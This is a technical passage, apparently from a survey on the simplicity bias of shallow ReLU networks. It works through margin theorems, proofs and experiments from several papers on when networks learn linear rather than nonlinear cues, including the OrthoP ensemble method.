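Half of the examples in each class now have x₂ = 0, a quarter have x₂ = 1, and a quarter have x₂ = −1. x₂ therefore no longer carries any information about the label, and a network trained on the augmented data would ignore it for that reason alone.

For XOR the effect is worse. The product x₁x₂ does not change when both coordinates change sign, so −x has the same label as x. Augmentation therefore adds every input a second time with the wrong label, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that a network might have learned a task that isn't linearly separable without the augmentation.

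Without augmentation, a bias-free ReLU network can learn XOR, because the rule is even and the even part of the network can represent it. Zhang and colleagues trained such a network on a four-point dataset similar to XOR. The network computed a nonlinear function, but its loss fell in several steps, and the curve overlapped with those of four separate linear networks, each trained on one of the points.

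## From 2021: Linear boundaries on data without symmetry

On symmetric data, the best straight boundary is at least as far from the data as any other boundary a bias-free two-layer network can represent, so the network loses nothing by learning it. Without symmetry, the same network can sometimes represent a much better bent boundary, but gradient flow can fail to find it. Lyu and colleagues proved that adding three points to any linearly separable dataset is enough to cause this.

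### Three added points

Let w\* again be the direction of the maximum-margin linear classifier, and w⊥ a unit vector perpendicular to it. The added points, all labeled positive, are Hw\*, εw\* + Kw⊥ and εw\* − Kw⊥. H and K are large and ε is small, so the first point lies far out along w\* and the other two lie close to the boundary, on opposite sides of the w\* axis.

The network and loss are the same as in the symmetric theorem, except that each output weight starts with a random sign and the same size as the neuron's hidden weights. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−m), gradient flow from small enough starting weights converges in direction to a network that computes ½φ(w\*·x). This function is a single leaky ReLU neuron with a linear boundary, and the network's normalized margin is not the largest possible.

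The smallest example has one original point, (−1, 0), which is negative. Adding (10, 0), (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) meets the conditions of the general theorem behind this result when α is ½. A bent alternative is the two-neuron network

φ(0.51x₁ + 0.86x₂) + φ(0.51x₁ − 0.86x₂)

which compares with the learned network as follows:

| Network | Normalized margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, boundary x₁ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
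| Bent, boundary x₁ = −0.56·\|x₂\| | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Early in training, the far point, (10, 0), makes all neurons with positive output weights turn to (1, 0). They are then active on both close points, whose gradient contributions along x₂ cancel. Without the far point, these neurons could settle near (0.65, 0.5) or (0.65, −0.5), where each is fully active on only one of the close points. Neurons with negative output weights turn to (−1, 0), where the leaky ReLU passes on only half of the far point's gradient. They grow at 0.57 times the exponential rate of the others, so if the starting weights are tiny, they are still negligible when the others fit the data. The theorem fails only if no neuron starts with a positive output weight.

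The two points close to the line x₁ = 0 determine how training ends. Tilting the line would bring it closer to one of them, so x₁ = 0 remains the best straight boundary. Both points are positive, and they alone have the smallest output margin, so neurons with negative output weights can do little to raise that margin. The network therefore stays equivalent to a single neuron.

The close points and the negative point form a 3-slab cue in x₂, but the far point does not fit it, because it is positive and has x₂ = 0. So the example does not contain two fully predictive cues. The theorem also requires the far point to be an outlier, beyond about 8.7. Still, the example shows that gradient flow can fail to find a bent boundary that is better by both measures and well within the network's capacity.

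### Orthogonally separable data

Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, proved convergence for ordinary ReLU networks under a condition on pairs of examples. A dataset is orthogonally separable if

xᵢ·xⱼ > 0 when the labels are equal, and xᵢ·xⱼ ≤ 0 when they differ

The network has no biases, both layers train by gradient flow on the logistic loss, and the starting weights are small and balanced between the layers. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−m), the network converges, after rescaling, to

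f(x) = c₊·ReLU(w₊·x) − c₋·ReLU(w₋·x)

Here w₊ is the shortest vector with w₊·x ≥ 1 on every positive example, and w₋ is the shortest vector with w₋·x ≥ 1 on every negative example. The constants c₊ and c₋ are positive unless one of the two groups of neurons is empty.

Under the condition on pairs, the G-function has a single resting direction for each sign of output weight. A neuron with a positive output weight becomes either inactive on all the data or active on every positive example and no negative one. After that, its gates never change. The network then consists of two separate linear networks, one for each class, and each converges to the maximum-margin direction for its class.

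In the opening example with x₁ = ±γ, the two positive inputs (γ, 1) and (γ, −1) have inner product γ² − 1, and each has inner product −γ² with the negative input (−γ, 0). The dataset is therefore orthogonally separable exactly when γ > 1. In that case, the learned directions are w₊ = (1/γ, 0) and w₋ = (−1/γ, 0), so the network does not use the slab cue.

The theorem also requires the examples closest to the boundary in each class to span the whole input space, which the single negative point (−γ, 0) cannot do. Phuong and Lampert think they could drop this requirement. Splitting that point into (−γ, 0.1) and (−γ, −0.1) satisfies the requirement without changing the learned directions. The theorem still excludes a negligible set of special datasets, and a hand-built dataset could be among them.

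The threshold γ = 1 also appeared in early alignment. A neuron pointing along (γ, 1) stays inactive on (γ, −1) only if their inner product is negative, so above the threshold no neuron can specialize in one slab value. The condition is probably stricter than necessary. For γ between 0.58 and 1, neurons along x₁ still grow faster than those in the slab directions, so a network with tiny starting weights should still learn the straight boundary. Below 0.58, a bent boundary also has the larger normalized margin.

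The condition on γ becomes stricter with more slabs. Suppose an odd number k of slabs are centred on zero and spaced one unit apart. The outermost two belong to the same class, and the product of their coordinates is −((k − 1)/2)², so γ must exceed (k − 1)/2, which is 2 for a 5-slab cue and 3 for a 7-slab cue. Both learned directions still lie on the linear axis, and each class now has enough slab values to meet the spanning condition.

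Additional slab coordinates have a similar effect. With 49 independent 3-slab cues, two positive inputs can disagree on all of them, so γ must exceed 7 to cover every pair. The datasets of Shah and colleagues are far from meeting this requirement. In LSN with 2,500 dimensions, the linear cue adds 1 to the inner product of two examples with equal labels, while the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 50.

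The theorem therefore applies where using the slab helps little. For γ above 1, even the best bent boundary is at most 12% farther from the three points than the straight one. However, the result doesn't depend on how often each slab value occurs, as long as both positive values do. In LSN, unequal frequencies would give the slab coordinate a consistent early push, but here any such preference disappears in the limit.

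In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) also determine the constants, under further assumptions about the data and the starting directions. Both classes end up with the same smallest output margin. In the example, the network therefore computes exactly x₁/4 once its weights have total length 1. They also show that the hidden activations of all training examples in a class fall on a single line. The inputs (γ, 1) and (γ, −1) even get identical activations, so retraining only the output layer could not recover the slab cue.

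The boundary in this example is straight because w₊ and w₋ point in opposite directions. If the negative input is (−2, ½) instead, and the positive inputs are (2, 1) and (2, −1), the data are still orthogonally separable, but w₋ no longer points directly opposite w₊. Both neurons are then inactive on a wedge of inputs, where the output is exactly zero, and the boundary between the classes is no longer one straight line. Phuong and Lampert deliberately used data whose two directions weren't opposite in their experiment. They trained 100 neurons by SGD on 500 examples in 20 dimensions. After training, the hidden weights had only two significant dimensions, and most neurons had a correlation above 0.9 with the predicted direction.

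### Agreement between neurons and the scale of the starting weights

Leaky ReLU networks avoid the wedge. *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers* (Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) studied them on linearly separable data, with half of the output weights fixed at v and the other half at −v. Its theorem assumes that from some time on, neurons with the same output weight are active on the same training examples, and every neuron's normalized preactivations stay at least a fixed distance from zero.

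Suppose the loss has also fallen below 1/n. Gradient flow then converges to a KKT point, where neurons with the same output weight and the same gates have the same hidden weights. The neurons in one half therefore share the hidden weights w, and those in the other half share u. The output is then a positive multiple of φ(w·x) − φ(u·x). Since the leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, the output has the same sign as (w − u)·x. The boundary is therefore straight, although the output need not be linear. The argument fails for the ordinary ReLU, which gives zero for every negative input.

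The agreement assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. A bias-free network can use a 3-slab cue only if it has neurons with the same output sign that are active on opposite slab values, and the assumption rules this out. Lyu and colleagues remark that it is unclear in advance why training would reach a state that satisfies the assumption.

An experiment by Sarussi and colleagues suggests that small starting weights help. They trained 100 leaky ReLU neurons on linearly separable points in the plane. Starting weights with standard deviation 0.001 led to two tight clusters of neurons and a straight boundary. A standard deviation of 30 led to no clusters and a visibly nonlinear boundary. On Gaussian data and pairs of handwritten digits, they measured how far the neurons were from their cluster averages. If every neuron is within r of its average, the network agrees with a linear classifier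 on every input x with

|(w̄ − ū)·x| ≥ 2r‖x‖

where w̄ and ū are the two averages. With small starting weights, the fraction of data points outside this region fell to zero. With large ones it did not.

Sarussi and colleagues also proved that SGD reaches any loss ε within order n⁴/ε² updates on linearly separable data, whatever the network's width or the scale of its starting weights. Large starting weights probably produce a nonlinear boundary because the neurons can fit the data without changing direction much, as in lazy training. The nonlinear boundary may therefore reflect the neurons' random starting directions rather than a nonlinear cue that the network has learned.

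### Nearly orthogonal inputs

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, proved that the neurons agree at every KKT point if the inputs are nearly perpendicular. For inputs of equal length, their condition is

‖x‖² ≥ (3n/α³) · max |xᵢ·xⱼ|

where the maximum is over pairs of different examples. Their leaky ReLU network has fixed output weights of ±1/√m, and gradient flow trains the hidden layer. From any starting weights, training ends as follows:

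- All neurons with the same output sign have the same hidden weights, so the matrix of hidden weights has rank at most two.
- Every training example has the same output margin.
- The network has the largest possible normalized margin, with only the hidden weights counted in the norm.
- The boundary is straight.

Rank two means that the output depends on only two projections of the input, a case of the low-dimensional dependence that Morwani and colleagues later studied.

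The straight boundary may not have the largest input margin, even among straight boundaries. If the two groups of neurons are the same size, its margin is at least (1 + α)/2 times the largest, or 55% of it for α = 0.1. The guarantee is weaker when the groups differ in size.

The theorem's independence from starting weights is compatible with the experiment with standard deviation 30, because that experiment ran for a finite time and used data in the plane, where 100 points can't be nearly perpendicular. For 100 standard Gaussian inputs and α = ½, the theorem's condition requires roughly 100 million dimensions.

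In such data, a straight boundary doesn't imply that the network uses a linear cue. Frei and colleagues consider noisy XOR data with positive clusters around μ₁ and −μ₁ and negative clusters around μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and equally long. No linear classifier does better than guessing on new examples. But with enough noise dimensions, any training set can be classified perfectly by some straight boundary, and by the theorem the network converges to such a boundary, which gets 50% of new examples wrong.

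The same thing would happen on LSN with few examples. The learned direction is roughly the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training set. With n examples, the linear cue contributes about n to the score of a new input, and the noise contributes a random amount of order √(nd). For n = 100 and d = 100 million, the ratio of cue to noise is 0.001, so test accuracy would be about 50.04%. The network doesn't use the slab cue, and it barely uses the linear cue. The LSN theorem of Shah and colleagues covers training sets with at least on the order of d² examples, where the noise averages out.

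Frei and colleagues studied gradient descent with finite steps using the stable rank, which is the sum of the weight matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. They proved that on nearly orthogonal data, with a smoothed leaky ReLU and small starting weights, one step reduces the stable rank to a constant, and it stays bounded afterward. They also trained ReLU networks with biases and 512 neurons on CIFAR-10 photos, a setting the theory does not cover. The stable rank never fell below 74 with default starting weights, but it dropped to 3.25 with weights 50 times smaller. Accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, so the starting scale can greatly change the learned weights with little effect on test performance.

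### Linear targets and orthogonal data in 2026

*When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) replaces gradient flow with gradient descent on a finite sample. A network with two ReLU neurons learns a linear target a·x from Gaussian inputs, with both layers trained on the squared loss. The Gaussian distribution is symmetric, but a finite sample from it is not, so the gates no longer cancel exactly.

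Even this task has infinitely many bad stationary points. At each one, both neurons lie on the same side, so the network matches the target on half the inputs and outputs zero on the other half. Gradient descent avoids these points if the output weights start with opposite signs and all weights start moderately small. The neurons align with a and −a, grow, and then converge to the exact solution at a geometric rate. The number of examples only has to be proportional to the dimension. In experiments with random signs, two-neuron networks got stuck whenever both output weights had the same sign, which happens half the time.

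With four neurons, the network still learned the linear function, but no individual neuron pointed along a or −a. Only the sums over neurons with the same output sign did. A network can therefore compute a linear function without its neurons forming two tight clusters. These experiments did not include a competing nonlinear cue.

On orthogonal data, ordinary ReLU neurons behave differently from the leaky ones that Frei and colleagues studied. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analyses regression with the squared loss on exactly perpendicular inputs of length 1. As the starting weights go to zero, the loss stays on long plateaus separated by sudden drops. At each drop, one new neuron grows, fits all the remaining examples on which it is active, and then stops changing. The final sum of squared weights is within a constant factor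 of the smallest sum that can fit the data.

The leak explains the difference. When inputs are perpendicular, a ReLU neuron that is inactive on one example stays inactive there, because gradients from the other examples cannot activate it. A leaky neuron still gets a fraction α of the gradient from that example and can eventually turn towards it. Leaky neurons with the same output sign can therefore come to agree on every example, while ReLU neurons remain active on different examples and keep different directions. Frei and colleagues had conjectured that the linear boundary may not carry over to the ordinary ReLU. Town and colleagues' result is consistent with this, though it concerns regression, not classification.

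## 2023: Networks that depend on one projection of the input

The networks studied in 2021 had no biases, so a straight boundary was often the best they could learn. Morwani and colleagues added biases so that a network could represent the bent boundary, and they allowed any number of nonlinear cues alongside the linear one. They proved that the network with the largest normalized margin still uses only the linear cue. Their analysis of training is less complete than Lyu and colleagues', because it requires an infinitely wide network and assumes that gradient flow converges.

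### A definition without named cues

The shuffling test of Shah and colleagues works only if someone knows which coordinates make up each cue. For photos nobody has such a list, so Morwani and colleagues define simplicity bias through subspaces of the input. A projection matrix P keeps the part of an input that lies in a chosen subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest, so that x = Px + P⊥x. A network f has low-dimensional dependence if some P satisfies three conditions:

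- The subspace has k dimensions, where k is much smaller than the input dimension d.
- For two random inputs x and x′, the network puts the mixed input Px + P⊥x′ in the same class as x, with probability at least 1 − ε₁.
- A new network trained only on P⊥x comes within ε₂ of the accuracy of f.

The third condition requires that the ignored part of the input could also have predicted the label. This matters because a network that ignores pure noise would satisfy the first two conditions.

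In the opening example with added noise coordinates, the straight boundary x₁ = 0 and the bent boundary 2x₁ + |x₂| = ½ both meet the definition with k = 1 and both errors at zero. For the bent boundary, the left side is at least 2 when x₁ = 1 and at most −1 when x₁ = −1, so x₁ decides the class of every mixed input. The bent classifier does use x₂, but x₂ can change the class only at values of x₁ that never occur in the data. Low-dimensional dependence is therefore weaker than ignoring a cue completely.

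### The independent-features model

The theorem covers data whose coordinates are independent once the label is known, an assumption familiar from naive Bayes classifiers. Within this model, Morwani and colleagues require the following:

- The first coordinate is a linear cue with gap γ. Its values are at least γ for positive examples and at most −γ for negative ones, and both classes have values right up to the edge of the gap.
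- Every other coordinate can take the value 0 in the negative class and both −1 and +1 in the positive class, so none of them is linearly separable.
- At least one of the other coordinates never takes the same value in both classes, so it is enough to classify every example.

These conditions restrict which values occur but not how often. A 3-slab cue meets them even if +1 is three times as common as −1. A 5-slab or 7-slab cue meets them if the central slab is negative and the slabs next to it contain −1 and +1. A noise coordinate also meets them if it can take all three values in both classes. The XOR rule does not meet them, because its two coordinates depend on each other once the label is known.

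### Where a very wide network ends up

An infinitely wide network is a distribution over neurons. Each neuron has hidden weights w, a bias b and an output weight a, scaled so that a² + b² + ‖w‖² = 1. The output is the average over this distribution:

f(x) = E[ a · ReLU(w·x + b) ]

Because each neuron's squared weights add up to 1, the smallest output margin of f is also its normalized margin.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved that if gradient flow on such a network converges, the limit has the largest possible normalized margin. The earlier theory of late training guaranteed only a KKT point of the margin-maximization problem, where the margin can be much smaller.

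The improvement comes from the starting weights, which cover every direction. Late in training, a neuron grows at a rate set by a reweighted G-function, in which the examples with the smallest output margins count most. If the limit did not have the largest margin, some unused direction would have a higher growth rate than the directions in use. An infinitely wide network has neurons near that direction, and they would outgrow the others, so the network could not have converged. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) gives this argument in detail for a related theorem. A network whose neurons all start in one direction lacks these neurons, so it can stay at a KKT point that does not have the largest margin.

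The convergence assumption requires both the relative weights of the examples in the gradient and the distribution of neuron directions to converge. Chizat and Bach left both as open questions. Their theorem for the ordinary ReLU also uses the exponential loss e^(−q) on infinite data and needs an extra technical condition that they call "arguably too strong". The theorem gives no bound on the width or the training time. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, later extended a related guarantee to smooth activations such as GELU, but they also assume that a limit exists.

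Maximizing the normalized margin favours networks with few distinct neurons. For a given product |a|·‖(w, b)‖, a neuron's sum of squared weights is smallest when the two factors are equal, and it is then twice the product. The total penalty is therefore a sum of absolute contributions, which tends to concentrate the solution on a few neurons, like the sum of absolute coefficients in the regression model of Woodworth and colleagues. If only the output layer is trained, the penalty is a sum of squares instead, and the solution spreads over infinitely many neurons.

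Chizat and Bach saw this preference as an advantage. If a few directions separate the classes well, the exponent in their test-error bound depends on the number of those directions, not on d. They trained a network of 1,000 neurons on data in which two coordinates determined the label and the rest were noise. Training both layers gave lower test error than training only the output layer. In another run, they started from very large weights, and the network first approached the lazy solution and only later the one with the largest normalized margin. The solution a network seems to have reached can therefore depend on when training stops.

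### The network with the largest margin

The main theorem of Morwani and colleagues states that for γ ≥ 1, the network with the largest normalized margin is unique and has only two kinds of neuron, in equal shares:

| | Weight on x₁ | Other weights | Bias | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | γ/√(2(1 + γ²)) | 0 | 1/√(2(1 + γ²)) | 1/√2 |
| Second half | −γ/√(2(1 + γ²)) | 0 | 1/√(2(1 + γ²)) | −1/√2 |

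Averaging over the two halves gives

f(x) = [ ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx₁) ] / (4√(1 + γ²))

On a positive example with x₁ = γ, the first term in the brackets is γ² + 1. The second is zero, because 1 − γ² is not positive when γ ≥ 1. The output margin is therefore

(1 + γ²) / (4√(1 + γ²)) = √(1 + γ²)/4

and the calculation for x₁ = −γ is the same with the two terms exchanged. Examples further from zero have larger margins. For γ = 1 the normalized margin is √2/4 ≈ 0.354, the highest value for the opening example. If γ were less than 1, the opposing neurons would still be active on the positive example and would lower its output margin.

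The other coordinates do not appear in f, so changing them does not change the output. This property is stronger than low-dimensional dependence, which concerns only the predicted class. If x₁ became 0 at test time, the output would be 0 for every input, so the network could not use the slab cues to predict the label.

The convergence result also requires the inputs to have a bounded density and a bounded range. This requirement rules out the exact point values in the opening example, but the margin calculation doesn't depend on this requirement.

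### How the proof works

The proof in the appendix uses an upper bound that holds for any network. The smallest output margin is at most a weighted average of the output margins, for any choice of weights on the examples. This weighted average is also an average over the network's neurons, so it can't exceed the value for the best single neuron. If some choice of weights makes the best neuron's value equal to √(1 + γ²)/4, then no network can have a larger margin.

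Morwani and colleagues put half the weight on one negative input, with x₁ = −γ and all other coordinates 0. They divide the other half equally among the positive inputs with x₁ = γ and every other coordinate at −1 or +1. (The published formula has the two classes' weights swapped.) There are 2^(d−1) such inputs, and independence given the label guarantees that the data can contain all of them. The value of a single neuron is then

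(a/2) · ( E[ReLU(γw₁ + b + X)] − ReLU(b − γw₁) )

where X is the sum of w₂, …, w_d with random signs.

The value depends on the product of |a| and the length of (w, b), so the best neuron has 1/√2 for both. Suppose first that a is positive. Dropping the second ReLU can only increase the value, which leaves the first one to bound. Let α = γw₁ + b, and let V = w₂² + … + w_d² be the squared weight on the nonlinear coordinates. The published proof combines the Cauchy–Schwarz and Chebyshev inequalities at this point, but there is a shorter route. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2 and X has mean 0 and variance V,

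E[ReLU(α + X)] ≤ ½ · ( α + √(α² + V) )

The weight left for w₁ and b gives α² ≤ (1 + γ²)(½ − V). Inserting this yields

α² + V ≤ (1 + γ²)/2 − γ²V

Both parts of the bound therefore shrink as V grows, so any weight on the nonlinear coordinates lowers the bound, however many coordinates share that weight. When V = 0, the neuron's value is at most √(1 + γ²)/4, and only the first kind of neuron in the table reaches this value.

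If a is negative, the value is at most ReLU(b − γw₁)/(2√2). This bound has the same maximum, and only the second kind of neuron reaches it. A network with the largest margin therefore contains only the first and second kinds of neurons. If a share λ of the neurons is of the first kind, the smallest output margins of the two classes are λ√(1 + γ²)/2 and (1 − λ)√(1 + γ²)/2. The smaller of these is largest when λ = 1/2.

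### Why the norm favours the linear cue

Shah and colleagues had expected that a "large-margin" network on their LSN data "should give equal weight" to the linear and slab coordinates. They argued that a network with a straight boundary sacrifices margin. This is correct for the input margin but not for the normalized margin, as a calculation for the slab cue alone shows.

The best network that uses only x₂ has three kinds of neuron. Two-fifths of them compute ReLU(x₂), two-fifths compute ReLU(−x₂), and one-fifth have only a bias and a negative output weight. After scaling each neuron to the unit sphere, the output is

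f(x) = ½ · ( 0.4·|x₂| − 0.2 ) = 0.2·|x₂| − 0.1

which is 0.1 at x₂ = ±1 and −0.1 at x₂ = 0. The normalized margin is thus 0.1.

The same kind of upper bound shows that nothing better exists. Put weight ⅕ on each of the two positive values and ⅗ on 0. A neuron with weight w on x₂ has the value

a · [ ⅕·ReLU(b + w) + ⅕·ReLU(b − w) − ⅗·ReLU(b) ]

The first two ReLUs add up to at most 2·ReLU(b) + |w|, so if a is positive, the value is at most a·|w|/5. Since a² + w² is at most 1, a·|w| is at most ½, and the value is at most 0.1. The first two ReLUs also add up to at least 2·ReLU(b), so if a is negative, the value is at most |a|·ReLU(b)/5, which is also at most 0.1.

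In the opening example, a network that uses only the linear cue has a normalized margin of 0.354, and one that uses only the slab cue has a normalized margin of 0.1. A network that gives half of its neurons to each solution has a normalized margin of 0.227. Moving any neuron from the linear cue to the slab cue lowers the normalized margin, even though the boundary can move further from the data.

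Adding slab cues increases the discrepancy between the two margins. With 49 independent 3-slab cues and a linear cue at ±1, the nearest inputs of opposite classes are √53 ≈ 7.3 apart, so a boundary could be 3.6 from every input, while the straight boundary is only 1 away. But the normalized margin from the slabs is still at most 0.1, because the bound for one slab also holds for any number of them if the positive weight is spread evenly over all sign combinations. The network's total weight is limited, and dividing it equally among 49 cues gives each a 49th of the influence.

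A network can therefore maximize its normalized margin on these data without using the slabs, so the straight boundary need not reflect a failure of optimization. This does not explain the LSN theorem, which concerns a few steps of training on the hinge loss, but it suggests that longer training with the logistic loss would not make the network use the slabs.

#### Linear cues with a smaller gap

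The condition γ ≥ 1 is stricter than necessary. For smaller γ, the linear network can avoid the opposing neurons by using smaller biases, so that each neuron switches on exactly at the other class's value of x₁. Its normalized margin is then γ/(2√(1 + γ²)). Repeating the proof with these neurons shows that using only the linear cue remains optimal down to γ = 1/√7 ≈ 0.38, for any number of slab cues. With a single 3-slab cue, as in the opening example, the exact threshold is 1/√11 ≈ 0.30.

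| γ | Margin from the linear cue alone | Margin from the slab alone | Does the best network use the slab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.1 | No |
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.121 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.1 | Yes |

At γ = 0.25, the linear cue alone still beats the slab alone, but combining them beats either one. The corresponding threshold for networks without biases was 0.58, so the biases help the linear cue in this example.

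To cover 49 slab cues, Phuong and Lampert's condition for orthogonally separable data needed γ above 7. In this theorem, a gap of 1 is enough for any number of slab cues. The theorem still doesn't cover the LMS data of Shah and colleagues, because their linear cue starts at 0.1. Multiplying all inputs by 10 would raise the gap to 1, but the theorem still wouldn't apply because the slabs would also move outward.

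#### Rotated data and other architectures

The theorem also holds if the data are rotated, because a fully connected layer with these starting weights has no preferred direction. Other architectures can have one. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) describes an experiment with a linear cue along one direction and a nonlinear cue, the distance from the origin, in a separate plane. When the linear cue lay in a direction that suited the architecture poorly, the deep network learned the nonlinear cue. The two coordinates of that plane are not independent given the label, so these data are also outside the independent-features model.

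### The lazy regime

In the lazy regime, a very wide network tends towards the largest-margin classifier for its kernel. Morwani and colleagues proved that the network depends on a low-dimensional projection of the input in this regime too, but only for one narrow family of datasets. In these datasets, the linear coordinate is γ or −γ, and all other coordinates are random signs for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The gap γ must be at least 7 and less than a small constant times √d, where d is the dimension.

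Under these conditions, swapping the nonlinear coordinates of any two examples never changes the predicted class. The kernel classifier is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, and because the data are symmetric, all 2^(d−1) positive examples have the same coefficient. Each similarity depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. In high dimensions most positive examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the proof expands the similarity around a right angle to find where the prediction changes as x₁ varies.

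The location depends strongly on the slabs. If all the nonlinear coordinates are 0, the prediction is negative for x₁ ≤ 0 and positive from 0.73 upward. If they are ±1, the prediction stays positive until x₁ falls to somewhere between

−0.68γ − 1.68/γ and −0.905γ − 1.905/γ

With γ = 7, these limits are −5.0 and −6.6. The negative examples have x₁ = −7, so the linear cue only slightly outweighs the slabs.

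The lazy network therefore satisfies the definition while still using the nonlinear cues. If x₁ were set to 0 for every input at γ = 7, the lazy network would still classify all inputs correctly from the slabs, which the rich-regime network could not do. The same estimate implies that for γ below about 2.3, the lazy network would classify an input as positive if it had the linear value of a negative example and the slab values of a positive one. This range includes γ = 1, where the rich-regime theorem already applies.

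### Experiments on image features

To test the definition on real images, Morwani and colleagues froze a 50-layer network (ResNet-50) already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, then trained a two-layer ReLU network on its 2,048 output features. The two-layer network had 100 hidden neurons for most datasets and 8,000 for ImageNet.

In the rich regime, the effective rank of the hidden weight matrix, which measures how many directions the weights are spread over, fell sharply during training, leaving the matrix close to low rank. The paper therefore defined P as the projection onto the subspace of the matrix's strongest directions. It then replaced the rest of the input, P⊥x, with that of another image and measured how much the output and the predicted class changed.

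| Data | Dimensions kept by P | Change in output | Changed predictions | Accuracy | Accuracy of a second network without P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ImageNet classes | 1 | 29% | 6.4% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 34% | 12.0% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 25% | 6.8% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| Digits joined to photos | 1 | 39% | 5.4% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 150 | 16% | 13.1% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

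(Waterbirds contains photos of water and land birds, mostly on matching backgrounds.)

Exchanging the part inside P changed the output much more, by 92% to 132%, and changed almost every prediction on the full ImageNet data. A small subspace therefore has most of the influence on the class. But the dependence is approximate, since exchanging the part outside P still changed the output by 16% to 39%. On the two-class task, it changed 6.4% of predictions, which is about the network's error rate. The networks of Shah and colleagues came much closer to exact dependence on synthetic data, where shuffling all the slabs left the outputs essentially the same.

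Finite training probably explains part of the difference. The theorem describes a limit in which the hidden weights have only one direction left, while a real network's weights still have small components in many other directions. Real features are also unlikely to be independent given the label.

The second network's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 7.7 percentage points, so the ignored features contained nearly as much information about the label. This doesn't show that the first network preferred a linear cue to a nonlinear one. With two classes, any linear classifier depends on a single direction, so it satisfies the first two conditions. If the label information is spread over many correlated features, another linear classifier can still predict the label well after that direction is removed, so the third condition holds too. This is likely for the ResNet features, because the original network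 was trained to separate the ImageNet classes with a linear layer on top of them.

Morwani and colleagues also found support for this reading when they fitted a linear classifier to each network's decision boundary in a two-dimensional slice. The classifier reproduced 97.3% of the first network's decisions and 93.2% of the second's on Waterbirds, and 96.1% and 95.3% on the two-class task. The second network's boundary was more nonlinear in both cases, but a straight line still described most of it.

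*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists low-dimensional projections among the measures that rely on "carefully controlled datasets". The ImageNet result shows that one can compute the measure on ordinary photos. However, that result is hard to interpret as a choice between cues because, unlike with synthetic data, we don't know what the remaining coordinates contain.

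In the lazy regime, the hidden weights kept a high rank, so P could not be read from them. The paper instead reports a search for a subspace on which the frozen network predicted correctly while the rest of the input gave uninformative predictions. The resulting subspaces had between 1 and 200 dimensions. Exchanging the rest of the input changed 0.5% to 21% of the predictions and moved the outputs by 25% to 56%. Because the search looks for this kind of subspace, finding one is somewhat weaker evidence than in the rich regime. The effective rank also fell during training in networks with two and three hidden layers, though less in the early layers.

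### OrthoP: training a second network on the rest

The second network in these experiments is also the basis of OrthoP (short for orthogonal projection), a method for making classifiers more robust. OrthoP trains one network, removes the subspace P from all inputs, trains a second network on what remains, and averages the two networks' outputs.

On data from the independent-features model, the first step finds x₁. Removing x₁ sets that coordinate to 0 for every input, so the second network has to use the nonlinear cues. The two networks' outputs are then independent given the label. This addresses the problem that Shah and colleagues found with ordinary ensembles, whose members all learn the same linear rule.

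Morwani and colleagues measured how different two networks were by counting shared mistakes. The score is 0% if every mistake of the more accurate network is also a mistake of the other, and 100% if they share none. It was between 0% and 7% for independently trained networks and between 6% and 21% with OrthoP, though on the digit-and-photo data the three runs varied too much to draw a conclusion. OrthoP did about as well as or better than Evading-SB, an earlier method that trains a set of networks to differ from each other.

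Within each class, the correlation between the two networks' outputs fell from above 0.99 to between 0.79 and 0.94. In the independent-features model it would be 0. The networks therefore still relied on closely related information, which is further evidence that the subspace P and the rest of the features are not separate cues in real images.

As Gaussian noise added to the ResNet features grew stronger, the OrthoP ensemble kept its accuracy much better than an ensemble of two independently trained networks, and about as well as one built with Evading-SB. Averaging the OrthoP networks should help because noise that is equally strong in all directions affects the first network mainly inside P and the second only outside it, so the two disturbances are independent. If both networks have equally strong signals and equally strong noise, averaging them keeps the signal and reduces the standard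 deviation of the noise by a factor of √2. Averaging doesn't reduce the noise if both networks use the same direction, because they then receive the same noise.

Gaussian noise is a milder test than a shortcut that stops working. Waterbirds includes some birds on the wrong background, but the reported accuracy weights each combination of bird and background by its share of the training data, so these birds have little effect on the result. The experiments therefore don't establish whether OrthoP helps when the simplest cue indicates the wrong class. In the theoretical model, it would help only if the second network's output were large enough to outweigh the first's.

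## 2024–2025: Data that no linear classifier fits exactly

When a linear cue correctly classifies every training example, a trained network could end up with a straight boundary for two reasons. Training might favour straight boundaries themselves, or it might favour networks whose neurons point in only a few directions, and a straight boundary needs just one or two. Data that no linear classifier fits exactly can distinguish these explanations. A bias towards straight boundaries would make the network misclassify some examples, while a bias towards few directions would still allow a bent boundary made from a handful of neurons.

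### The fastest-growing neurons

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied networks without bias terms, trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss from small initial weights balanced between the layers. They put almost no conditions on the data, though for technical reasons they smoothed the ReLU very slightly and required an odd number of input dimensions.

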